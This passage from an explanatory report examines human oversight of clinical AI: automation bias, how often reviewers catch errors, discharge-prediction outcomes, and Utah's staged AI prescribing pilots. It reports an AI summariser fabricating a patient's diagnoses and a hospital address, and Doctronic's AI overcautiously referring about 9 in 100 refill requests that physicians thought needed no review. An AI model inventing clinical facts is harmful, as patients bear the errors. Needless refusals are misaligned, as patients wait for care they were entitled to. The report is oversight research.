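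The effort of checking may matter more. Suppose a draft summary contains 40 factual statements and a doctor needs 15 seconds to find each one in the record. Checking them all would take ten minutes, about as long as Stanford's doctors took per summary before they had AI drafts. A doctor who checked everything would save no time, and saving time is the main reason hospitals buy the software. In practice, doctors check what looks odd. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to verify. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

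Checking whatever looks odd works well when errors stand out. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, that is a detection rate of about 88%. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, so the reader notices it. A language model's errors usually fit the sentence, which makes them harder to spot, and omissions are harder still. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured text makes automation bias worse, though none of the studies it found tested this directly.

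A long run of correct output also makes reviewers less vigilant. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
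|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that order from a general readiness to trust the software.

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for simply because it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a discharge summary is a different task, but if 1% of summaries contained an error, a doctor who signs ten a week would encounter one only about every ten weeks.

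Better software could therefore leave more errors in the signed documents. If the error rate fell from 5% to 2%, but doctors came to trust the drafts and their detection rate fell from 82% to 27%, the errors left per 1,000 documents would rise from 9 to about 15. Nobody has shown that detection falls this far on a ward. Hospitals that measure detection only in the first month, when staff are still wary, would miss a later decline.

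### When review adds little or makes the output worse

Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct outputs. If they do this to a share f of the 950 correct outputs, review reduces the total number of errors only when 50d is greater than 950f. At a detection rate d of 82%, f must be below 4.3%. At 27%, the limit is 1.4%, and it falls further as the software improves and leaves fewer errors to catch.

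A study from a 2,400-bed hospital in Seoul gives some support to this worry. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency doctors write discharge notes for 50 past cases and, after an hour's break, edit AI drafts for the same cases. Three other doctors then rated all the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

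| | Unedited AI draft | Draft after a doctor's edits | Doctor's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Conciseness | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Clinical utility | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.85 |

Editing made the notes shorter and slightly less complete and correct. For patients who had needed a specialist's opinion, the raters found the unedited drafts more useful than the edited ones. Doctors spent a median of 32 seconds on a note they edited, compared with nearly 70 seconds on one they wrote themselves, so this was a light review of short documents.

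The differences are small and somewhat uncertain. Each rater saw the same AI draft six times, once with each doctor's notes, and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts, but the other differences could have been due to chance. The raters also agreed least about correctness.

Average scores can hide the errors that matter most. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted this, but the least experienced left it in. One fabrication is too few to estimate a detection rate, though five out of six is close to the 82% for unsupported additions in the paediatric trial. Six other drafts left something out, and in 21 of 36 cases the doctors' own notes had left out the same thing. Song and colleagues infer that the missing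 items were unimportant. It could also mean that doctors and a model trained on doctors' notes overlook the same things, in which case review would rarely restore them.

Software that is better than the reviewer is a more serious challenge to human review. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose and debate diagnoses and decide which tests are worth their cost. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026), in a Korean news report, adds that there were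 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials solved 22% of them.

Microsoft compared the system with physicians working separately, not with physicians reviewing its answers. If physicians replaced the system's diagnosis with their own at every disagreement, accuracy on the hard cases would fall from 83% to 36%. Reviewers may do better than that, because it is easier to judge a proposed diagnosis than to think of the right one. Park also reports the news site TechCrunch's objection that hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, whereas the physicians in the comparison were internists and generalists.

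Neither study tested a live discharge. The Korean doctors edited notes about patients who had already gone home, and the raters scored the text, not the patients' outcomes. MAI-DxO solved simulated cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Diagnosis is also only part of a discharge decision, and the 82-year-old's doctors have known since her first day that she has pneumonia.

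There is some evidence that doctors in live practice are less suggestible than the experiments imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This comparison would have revealed wholesale copying, but probably not an occasional error that a doctor accepted from the chatbot.

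### Ways of improving review

The best-tested improvement is a case-specific warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 doctors with AI training into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

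The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a useful effect but uncertain in size. The trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light is also a form of AI review, so it carries the same risks of shared weaknesses and false reassurance.

Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on its form. Heat maps did little to help the participants in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats. According to the summary in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.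 One possible reason is that each step gives the radiologist something to check against the image, while a list makes a wrong answer look like part of a careful survey.

Source links make drafts easier to check. If a link takes the doctor to the right line of the notes in 3 seconds instead of 15, checking 40 statements takes two minutes instead of ten. The Stanford drafts had such links, and doctors never reported a wrong citation, according to epocrates. Every draft in the pilot had them, so nobody knows how many more errors the doctors caught because of them. Links would not have helped with the omissions, many of which involved events after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. A list of changes since the software last read the record would help more with omissions.

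A forced check makes the doctor do something before signing, like the retyping that reduced wrong-patient orders in New York. Software that drafts discharge summaries could leave the dose of each changed medicine blank for the doctor to fill in, much as the tool at Chelsea and Westminster leaves the whole section on medication changes to the doctor. It could also show each original abbreviation beside its expansion and make the doctor choose when there are two possible meanings. No trial of AI-drafted summaries has yet tested either idea. A hospital would have to limit forced checks to the few items where a mistake could do real harm, because a doctor who faces 40 checks will soon learn to get through them without reading.

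Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. A hospital could do the same by planting known errors in a few drafts and counting how many the doctors correct. If it had 10,000 discharges a year and planted an error in 1% of drafts, it would have 100 tests a year. If doctors caught 60, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. This also seems to be untested for discharge summaries.

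The planted errors would have to resemble the ones the software makes. If a hospital planted only invented procedures, it might measure a detection rate of about 80% while most of the wrong abbreviations got through. The record system would also need to hold each test summary after the doctor signed it, and remove any planted errors the doctor had missed, before sending it to the GP.

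## What happened to patients when software prompted or delayed care

To learn whether software left patients better or worse off, researchers have to compare deaths, readmissions and days in hospital between patients whose care involved it and similar patients whose care did not. A model's accuracy and a reviewer's detection rate do not measure these outcomes. Few hospitals that use discharge predictions have published such a comparison, and those that have usually measured speed more carefully than safety.

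### Shorter stays at Hartford HealthCare

The largest study comes from a group of seven hospitals in Connecticut. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes software that estimates each patient's chance of leaving within 24 or 48 hours and marks likely discharges with a green alert. Staff see the predictions when they review their patients together each day. *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics* (Siwicki, 2026) reports that staff compare the prediction with the discharge date the doctor expects. If the two differ, they discuss what is holding the patient up, but the doctor still sets the date.

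After three months, staff asked for a looser threshold so that the software would flag more patients. In tests at the main hospital, this raised the share of discharges it caught from 60% to 75% but lowered the share of green alerts that were correct from 70% to 62%. At the looser threshold, 38 of every 100 flagged patients did not go home within two days, so the alert would be a poor basis for discharging anyone automatically. The data are also eight hours old when staff see them at 8 a.m., because the system extracts them at midnight.

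Na and colleagues compared 15 units that had fully adopted the software by early 2023 with 12 that had not. The table shows the average length of stay, in days, from mid-January to mid-April of each year.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that adopted the software | 4.76 | 5.10 | 4.98 |
| Units that had not yet done so | 4.96 | 5.40 | 5.85 |

Stays in the comparison units grew by 0.89 days over the two years. If stays in the adopting units had grown by the same amount, they would have averaged 5.65 days. They averaged 4.98, so the estimated benefit is 0.67 days per patient, or about 12%. Stays in the adopting units were still longer than in 2021, so the estimate assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the software. Using 2022 as the baseline gives a benefit of 0.57 days, although five of the units were already piloting the software by then. A later, peer-reviewed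 version, *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare*, reports a benefit of 0.63 days. It also reports that doctors began the discharge paperwork earlier, which is a plausible way for predictions to shorten stays.

The software was probably not the only cause. The hospitals did not choose the units at random, and a unit with an enthusiastic leader may have been improving in other ways. In January 2026 Hartford reported that stays across the group were about 5% shorter than before the software. Siwicki quotes Daniel Kombert, a Hartford executive and co-author of the study, crediting the software together with standardised rounds, firm expected dates and a policy of keeping doctors on one unit where possible. Hartford created the company behind the software with another of the study's authors, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

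The evidence on safety is weaker. The 30-day readmission rate was about 3 percentage points lower among patients who had a green alert before they left. But Na and colleagues took these figures from early 2022, before the models went into routine use. The figures show that the software can identify patients who are already at low risk. The patients who matter most for safety are those sent home earlier because of an alert, and few if any of them could be in that comparison. The study does not report readmission or death rates from after the roll-out, so it is unknown whether the shorter stays harmed anyone.

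### The Adelaide Score

An Australian study measured readmissions after a tool called the Adelaide Score went live. The tool uses vital signs and laboratory results to rate from 0 to 100 how likely a patient is to be ready for discharge. At Lyell McEwin Hospital in South Australia, a senior nurse and a pharmacist received the names of high-scoring patients on shifts between Thursday and Sunday. The treating doctors do not see the score, which AusDoc's *Hospitals roll out software that tracks vital signs and ward notes* describes as a deliberate choice by the developers. This should protect the doctors' judgement from automation bias, though the nurse and pharmacist may still press them to discharge the patients the tool scores highly.

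*The Adelaide Score* (Kovoor, Stretton and colleagues) compared the first 28 days of April 2024, when the hospital used the score, with the same days in 2023. Across 2,968 admissions in the two periods, the median stay fell from 3.1 to 2.9 days, and readmissions within seven days fell from 7.1% to 5.0%. If the admissions were split evenly between the periods, that is about 31 fewer readmissions.

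Both figures improved, which is encouraging because discharging patients too early would normally raise readmissions. A pharmacist who checks medicines before discharge could well prevent some readmissions. But two months can differ for many reasons. The 2023 period included the whole four-day Easter weekend, when hospitals tend to discharge fewer people, while in 2024 only Easter Monday fell in April. Kovoor and colleagues also found no significant difference in length of stay among patients who left at a weekend, when one would expect this team to have the most effect.

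They also found no significant difference in deaths, but they counted only deaths in hospital. If the 82-year-old with pneumonia went home too soon and died there, she would not be counted among the deaths or the readmissions. A study of discharge needs to count deaths wherever they happen, for at least a few weeks after discharge.

The projected saving of A$9.6 million a year is also doubtful. It is based on the fall in the median length of stay, but the number of bed days a hospital uses depends on the average. If the typical patient leaves slightly sooner but a few very long stays get longer, the hospital may save nothing.

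*The Adelaide Score*, by Bacchi and Leslie, reports that the median stay rose from 1.7 to 2.0 days, across 2,097 admissions, when four hospitals had an unplanned withdrawal of the score and several related digital tools. An effect that reverses when a tool is withdrawn is more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison, but these tools were withdrawn together, so the study can't separate their effects. Both authors helped to develop or test the score.

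### Predictions that changed little

Randomised trials have been less favourable. During the pandemic, NYU Langone showed clinicians a green, orange or red score for some COVID-19 patients and hid it for others. Green meant a low risk of complications, so the patient might be ready to leave. NYU Langone's *COVID-19 Predictive Model* concludes that showing the score was safe but did not shorten stays. The hospital has since added its tool for predicting nursing-facility care to the record system as an option, with predictions that expire after five days. It hopes to run a randomised trial of this tool but has not yet run one.

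One explanation is that doctors ignore these predictions. *Assessing an Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Prediction Tool* (Dunn, Schmer and Truong) found that case managers, who arrange care after discharge, widely used a 48-hour prediction, while clinicians made limited use of it. Many intended users had not heard of the tool or doubted its accuracy. A tool used this way might still help case managers, but it would have little effect on the medical decision.

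In a trial at Kaiser Permanente in northern California, Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) tested a follow-up programme that used machine learning to decide which patients to enrol. The programme offered a medication check, help with booking a primary care visit and weekly telephone calls for a month. The researchers randomly assigned 9,959 low-risk patients at 19 hospitals to the programme or to usual care. Within 30 days, 7.7% of patients in the programme and 8.2% of those receiving usual care returned to hospital, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the hospitals' readmissions fell significantly over time relative to the number expected. Better targeting or something unrelated to the software may have caused this fall. If the researchers had compared only the periods before and after the programme began, it would have looked more clearly successful.

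It is still unclear how Pacmed Critical affects patient outcomes. The Dutch software estimates a patient's risk of dying or returning to intensive care within seven days of leaving it, and the physician makes the discharge decision. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* reports that three hospitals in the Netherlands use it as decision support, and ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) reports that a network of seven teaching hospitals began introducing it in 2023.

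ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of Clinical Implementation of Machine Learning Based Decision Support* describes a study of 1,500 patients that is still enrolling, and gives no results. Intensive care doctors record whether a patient is ready for discharge and how likely the patient is to return, then look at the software's estimate and answer again. This is a good way to find out whether staff act on the software. The study includes only patients whom the team already considers eligible for discharge, so it could show that the software delays unsafe discharges but not that it finds overlooked patients who are well enough to leave.

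### Alerts for sepsis and deterioration

Researchers have studied outcomes more thoroughly for software that prompts treatment. Results for one sepsis alert do not apply to another, as the first Epic model's weak early performance showed.

Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five American hospitals. Software called TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) had flagged these patients before anyone started antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a 3.3 percentage point lower risk of dying in hospital, after adjustment for how ill they were. Many people took this as evidence that the software saved lives.

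All of these patients had an alert, however, so the study compared quick responses with slow or missing ones and could not show how the patients would have fared without the software. How quickly staff respond also depends on the patient. A nurse will probably confirm the alert at once for a 40-year-old man with a high fever and low blood pressure. An 82-year-old who has no fever and is only a little confused is harder to recognise as septic, and more likely to die.

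Suppose the software flags 1,000 patients and a quick response doesn't change any patient's outcome. Six hundred are clear cases, and 10% of them die. The other 400 are puzzling cases, and 20% of them die. Staff respond quickly to 80% of the clear cases and 30% of the puzzling ones.

| | Quick response | Slow or no response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 480 patients, 48 deaths | 120 patients, 12 deaths |
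| Puzzling cases | 120 patients, 24 deaths | 280 patients, 56 deaths |
| All patients | 600 patients, 72 deaths (12%) | 400 patients, 68 deaths (17%) |

In this example, quick responses appear to prevent five deaths per 100 patients but actually prevent none. Adams and colleagues used statistical adjustment, which removes this bias only to the extent that the record includes what made a case puzzling. A patient who dies an hour after the alert may also be counted as a slow response because nobody had time to confirm the alert. When a ward is overwhelmed, staff do everything late, including responding to alerts. The bias can also make quick responses look less helpful than they are, if staff respond to the sickest patients first.

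A study of discharge software would give biased results if it compared patients whose recommendation a doctor accepted at once with all other patients. Doctors would probably accept quickly when a patient is young, plainly well and has family at home, and those patients would have few readmissions whatever the software recommended.

Aaron Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied two emergency departments in San Diego before and after the hospitals switched on COMPOSER, a sepsis model that sends alerts to nurses. They counted every sepsis patient, whether or not anyone responded to the alert. Among 6,217 patients, the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The earlier period began in January 2021 and included some of the worst months of the pandemic, which makes it a difficult baseline.

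Two randomised trials published in 2025 give stronger evidence. In one, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues switched on a sepsis alert in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals in random order. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. But patients on wards with the alert also had more cases of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, and more emergency calls for cardiac arrest.

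Sarah Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN, software that predicts deterioration partly from how often nurses check and write about a patient, which they do more when they are worried. The team randomised 74 hospital units with about 61,000 patient stays. In the units that used CONCERN, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower and stays were about a tenth shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common, but counting these as harm could be misleading, because moving a deteriorating patient sooner is one way the software could save her life.

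An accurate score can also have little effect on treatment. In a Dutch trial, doctors in one emergency department assessed each patient and made a plan, then saw a score for the risk of death within 31 days for about half of the patients. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that the score predicted deaths better than the doctors' intuition, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.73 to 0.76. The score was higher than the doctors expected in about a quarter of cases, but it changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients. In each group, 45 people died. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths, but any such effect was unlikely with so few changes to treatment. The doctors had already decided on a plan when they saw the score, and a risk of death does not suggest any particular treatment.

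### Errors that reached the patient

In July 2025 *Fortune* reported on an error in a patient summary produced by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that a London GP practice used to summarise documents. The man had been treated for tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain, probably from heart disease, and type 2 diabetes, along with medicines for it. It also gave a made-up hospital address in "Health City". A member of staff noticed the summary was wrong, but was distracted while correcting it and saved the original version by mistake. The error was discovered after the NHS invited the man to diabetic screening because his record now listed diabetes.

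The NHS called this a one-off human error, which describes only the last step. The software had generated the false diagnosis, and a simple rule could have caught an address in Health City. The case also shows a gap in how researchers measure review, because detecting the error, as a reviewer did here, protected the patient only if the correction reached the record.

Other serious cases involve ordinary software. In 2019 England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch reported on the case of Ann Midson, a 75-year-old woman with incurable cancer. After she left hospital she took two powerful blood thinners together, because a change to her medicines had not carried through to what she took at home. The investigators criticised the hospital's incomplete use of its electronic prescribing system. Someone who reviewed only the hospital's side of her record might not have noticed the problem.

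In July 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported on a new record system in Spokane, Washington. When a clinician sent an order to a destination the system did not recognise, the system put it in a queue that staff did not know about, without warning the clinician. More than 11,000 orders went into this queue. One was for a follow-up appointment for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. Nobody booked the appointment, and the patient later called a crisis line with a plan for suicide and was hospitalised. Reviewers concluded that the lost orders had harmed 149 patients.

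### Letters that waited for a signature

Failures also occur when nobody releases a correct document. In September 2023 the BBC reported that about 24,000 letters from senior doctors at Newcastle Hospitals, some dating back to 2018, had never reached patients and their GPs. Most explained what should happen after the patient left hospital, and others set out care that specialist clinics wanted the patient to have. Letters that needed approval from more than one senior doctor had gone into a record-system folder that few staff knew about. That summer, staff had told inspectors about delays, and the hospital then found that most of its consultants had unsent letters.

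Over five years, 24,000 letters went unsent, about 13 a day, which was few enough for each department to overlook. Doctors believed the letters had gone, and GPs did not know they existed. The hospital apologised and began to review the letters for harm to patients. No AI was involved, but AI drafts waiting for sign-off could get stuck in the same way.

A hospital that requires sign-off therefore has to count unsigned items as well as signed ones. A daily list of unsigned letters, with the age of the oldest, would have revealed the problem at Newcastle within weeks.

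### What incident reports can and cannot show

A single well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible and show which checks it got past, but it can't show how often such failures happen. Twenty reported errors would be a reported error rate of 1% for a tool that handled 2,000 cases, but 0.001% for one that handled 2 million. Public reports rarely include the number of cases the software handled. Spokane is a partial exception, because the lost orders were still in the queue and investigators could count them.

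The reports also miss most errors that nobody connects with software. A GP who receives an incorrect discharge summary may not know that a language model drafted it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that hospitals' existing safety systems may not capture problems with AI, and advises hospitals to add AI categories to their incident forms. A rise in reports after such a change would not necessarily mean that care had become more dangerous.

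The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a public database of problems with medical devices. David Lyell and colleagues (2023) found 266 reports in it from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Sixteen per cent described actual harm. Most reports concerned poor data going into the device, such as a faulty image. Only 7% involved how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely as the others to involve harm. Discharge software that does not count as a medical device may never appear in the database.

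ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates safety problems, ranked AI as the top health technology hazard for 2025 and the misuse of AI chatbots as the top hazard for 2026. These rankings reflect experts' judgement about where harm is likely, not counts of injured patients. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which replaced the branch that investigated Ann Midson's case, has only recently turned to AI. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (September 2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive announced an investigation of software that listens to hospital consultations and writes the notes.

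### No outcome studies of automatic discharge

No published study shows whether automatically carrying out an inpatient discharge recommendation harms or helps patients. Clinicians still sign off on discharges in every published deployment, so researchers have had no automatically discharged patients to follow.

The results from Hartford and Adelaide don't show what would happen if software discharged patients without review, because staff there decided which of its suggestions to follow. If staff ignored most of the bad ones, the software acting alone would do more harm than those studies could detect. It might also do more good, by discharging well patients at hours when no doctor is free to see them. DERM's missed cancers are the nearest thing to evidence about unreviewed discharge, but those patients were living at home before the software assessed them and did not depend on hospital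 care to stay alive.

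## How much supervised experience justifies removing review

A hospital that wanted to allow automatic discharge would first have to collect its own evidence while clinicians still checked the software's work. Under staged authorisation, the software's permission to act widens in steps as it performs safely under supervision, and narrows if it stops doing so. The difficulty is deciding how many safe cases are enough.

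### From silent running to sampled audits

| Stage | What the software does | What clinicians do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Makes recommendations that ward staff never see | Decide as usual, and researchers compare the two later | Nobody learns what would have happened to patients the doctors kept |
| Full review | Recommends | Approve or refuse every case before anything happens | Reviewers may defer to the software |
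| Review afterwards | Acts | Check every case within days | Errors reach patients before anyone sees them |
| Sampled audits | Acts | Check a share of the cases | Most rare errors fall outside the sample |

The hospital also has to set a limit in advance, such as a number of serious errors, at which it will return the software to an earlier stage.

A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year could run the software silently, with its recommendations hidden from doctors, and compare it with their decisions on 3,000 discharges in under four months without changing anyone's care. Because the doctors never see the recommendations, automation bias cannot inflate the agreement. But if the software would have sent an 82-year-old patient home on Monday and her doctor kept her until Thursday, the comparison cannot show which decision was right.

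### Utah's prescription pilots

The best-documented American example of staged authorisation is Utah's agreement to let an AI renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular state rules for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office signed its first medical agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The service went live in January 2026. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

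A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The signed text, Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases. Physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but its list of benchmarks gives no passing scores. The state later tightened the first phase. According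 to Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescription refill pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. In about 9 of every 100 requests, then, a patient waited for a review that the physician thought unnecessary. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes a data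 sheet that describes overcaution as welcome in a new system.

Doctronic also reports a higher agreement figure, 97%, which counts cases that a second physician approved after the first had wanted more information. The second physician approved about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed. This method can only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the 91% of cases that the first physician had approved. If a second physician had also reviewed those and rejected 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in only about 83% of cases (0.91 × 0.91).

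However, disagreement is not always error. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risk. A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention her kidney disease, the software and the reviewer could both approve a drug that was no longer safe for her. In its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of AI Policy weighed whether to require access to the patient's health record, and the slides list better record access among the changes to the pilot.

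About three months after launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial term ended in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the state.

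### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI may start a treatment. The pilot covers only topical medicines for mild to moderate acne in adults. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician.

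The Utah Office of AI Policy confirms the approval by two physicians, the weekly review and the sample of at least 10%. It does not confirm the figure of 100, and says instead that a company must show its results "across hundreds of cases" before applying for the second stage. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Doctronic would fail the same standard with 91% agreement and pass with 97%, so a regulator has to specify how to count agreement as well as how much to require.

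Nolla's first two stages must last at least 12 weeks in total, so the pilot cannot reach sampled audits before the end of December 2026.

### Objections to the pilots

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the pilot only after it launched. It argued that every renewal needs clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps renewing without reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This addressed the board's concern about the pilot's first phase but not about its later phases. The board and the state have since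 formed a joint working group.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, objects on principle. Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* separates AI as a tool from the practice of medicine, and its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* rules out licensing AI. techdatorom's *utah becomes first state to pilot ai for prescription renewals* quotes the AMA's John Whyte on Doctronic, warning that AI "without physician input" poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Utah's first phases include a good deal of physician input, so this objection is strongest once physicians check only a sample. Doctors also have a professional interest in who may prescribe, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

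### What a clean record proves

Suppose the software makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of n cases in a row without a serious error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

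After 100 clean cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases. If one serious error occurs, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, so the hospital needs about 4,700 cases to rule out the same rate.

The 3% figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, so software with 100 clean cases may well have a much lower rate of serious errors. But 100 cases are a weak test, because software that made a serious error in 1% of cases would still have a 37% chance of completing all 100 without one (0.99^100).

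The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only a share d, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), because the record shows errors at a rate of p × d instead of p. The table uses the 60% detection rate assumed earlier for discharge and the 27% that doctors achieved for wrong abbreviations in the paediatric trial.

| Clean cases | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 27% |
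|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| 250 (Doctronic, per medicine group) | 1.2% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 600 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.37% |

Poor review therefore makes software look ready for less review. Nolla's use of two physicians helps. If together they caught 84% of errors, like the two independent reviewers in the earlier example, 100 clean cases would lower the limit to 3.6%. But d may be close to zero for errors caused by a fact nobody asked about, and clean cases would then be weak evidence, however many there were.

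Hospitals should count the software's errors, including those that physicians corrected, as well as the harm that patients suffered. If two physicians approve every prescription, a lack of serious adverse events shows that the software and the physicians are safe together. It is weak evidence that the software is safe alone, because the physicians may have stopped the dangerous prescriptions.

Cases are often not independent. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If the software makes an error about a patient's kidney disease, it may repeat that error for each of her drugs. If the 250 prescriptions came in sets of three per patient, with a correlation of 0.5 between errors in the same set, they would be equivalent to about 125 independent cases (250 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5)). The limit would then be 2.4%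 instead of 1.2%.

Grouping can also hide a dangerous drug. The agreement's list of medicines puts the blood thinner apixaban in the same class as aspirin. If Utah's groups follow those classes, 250 clean renewals could be mostly for aspirin.

### How many cases a hospital should ask for

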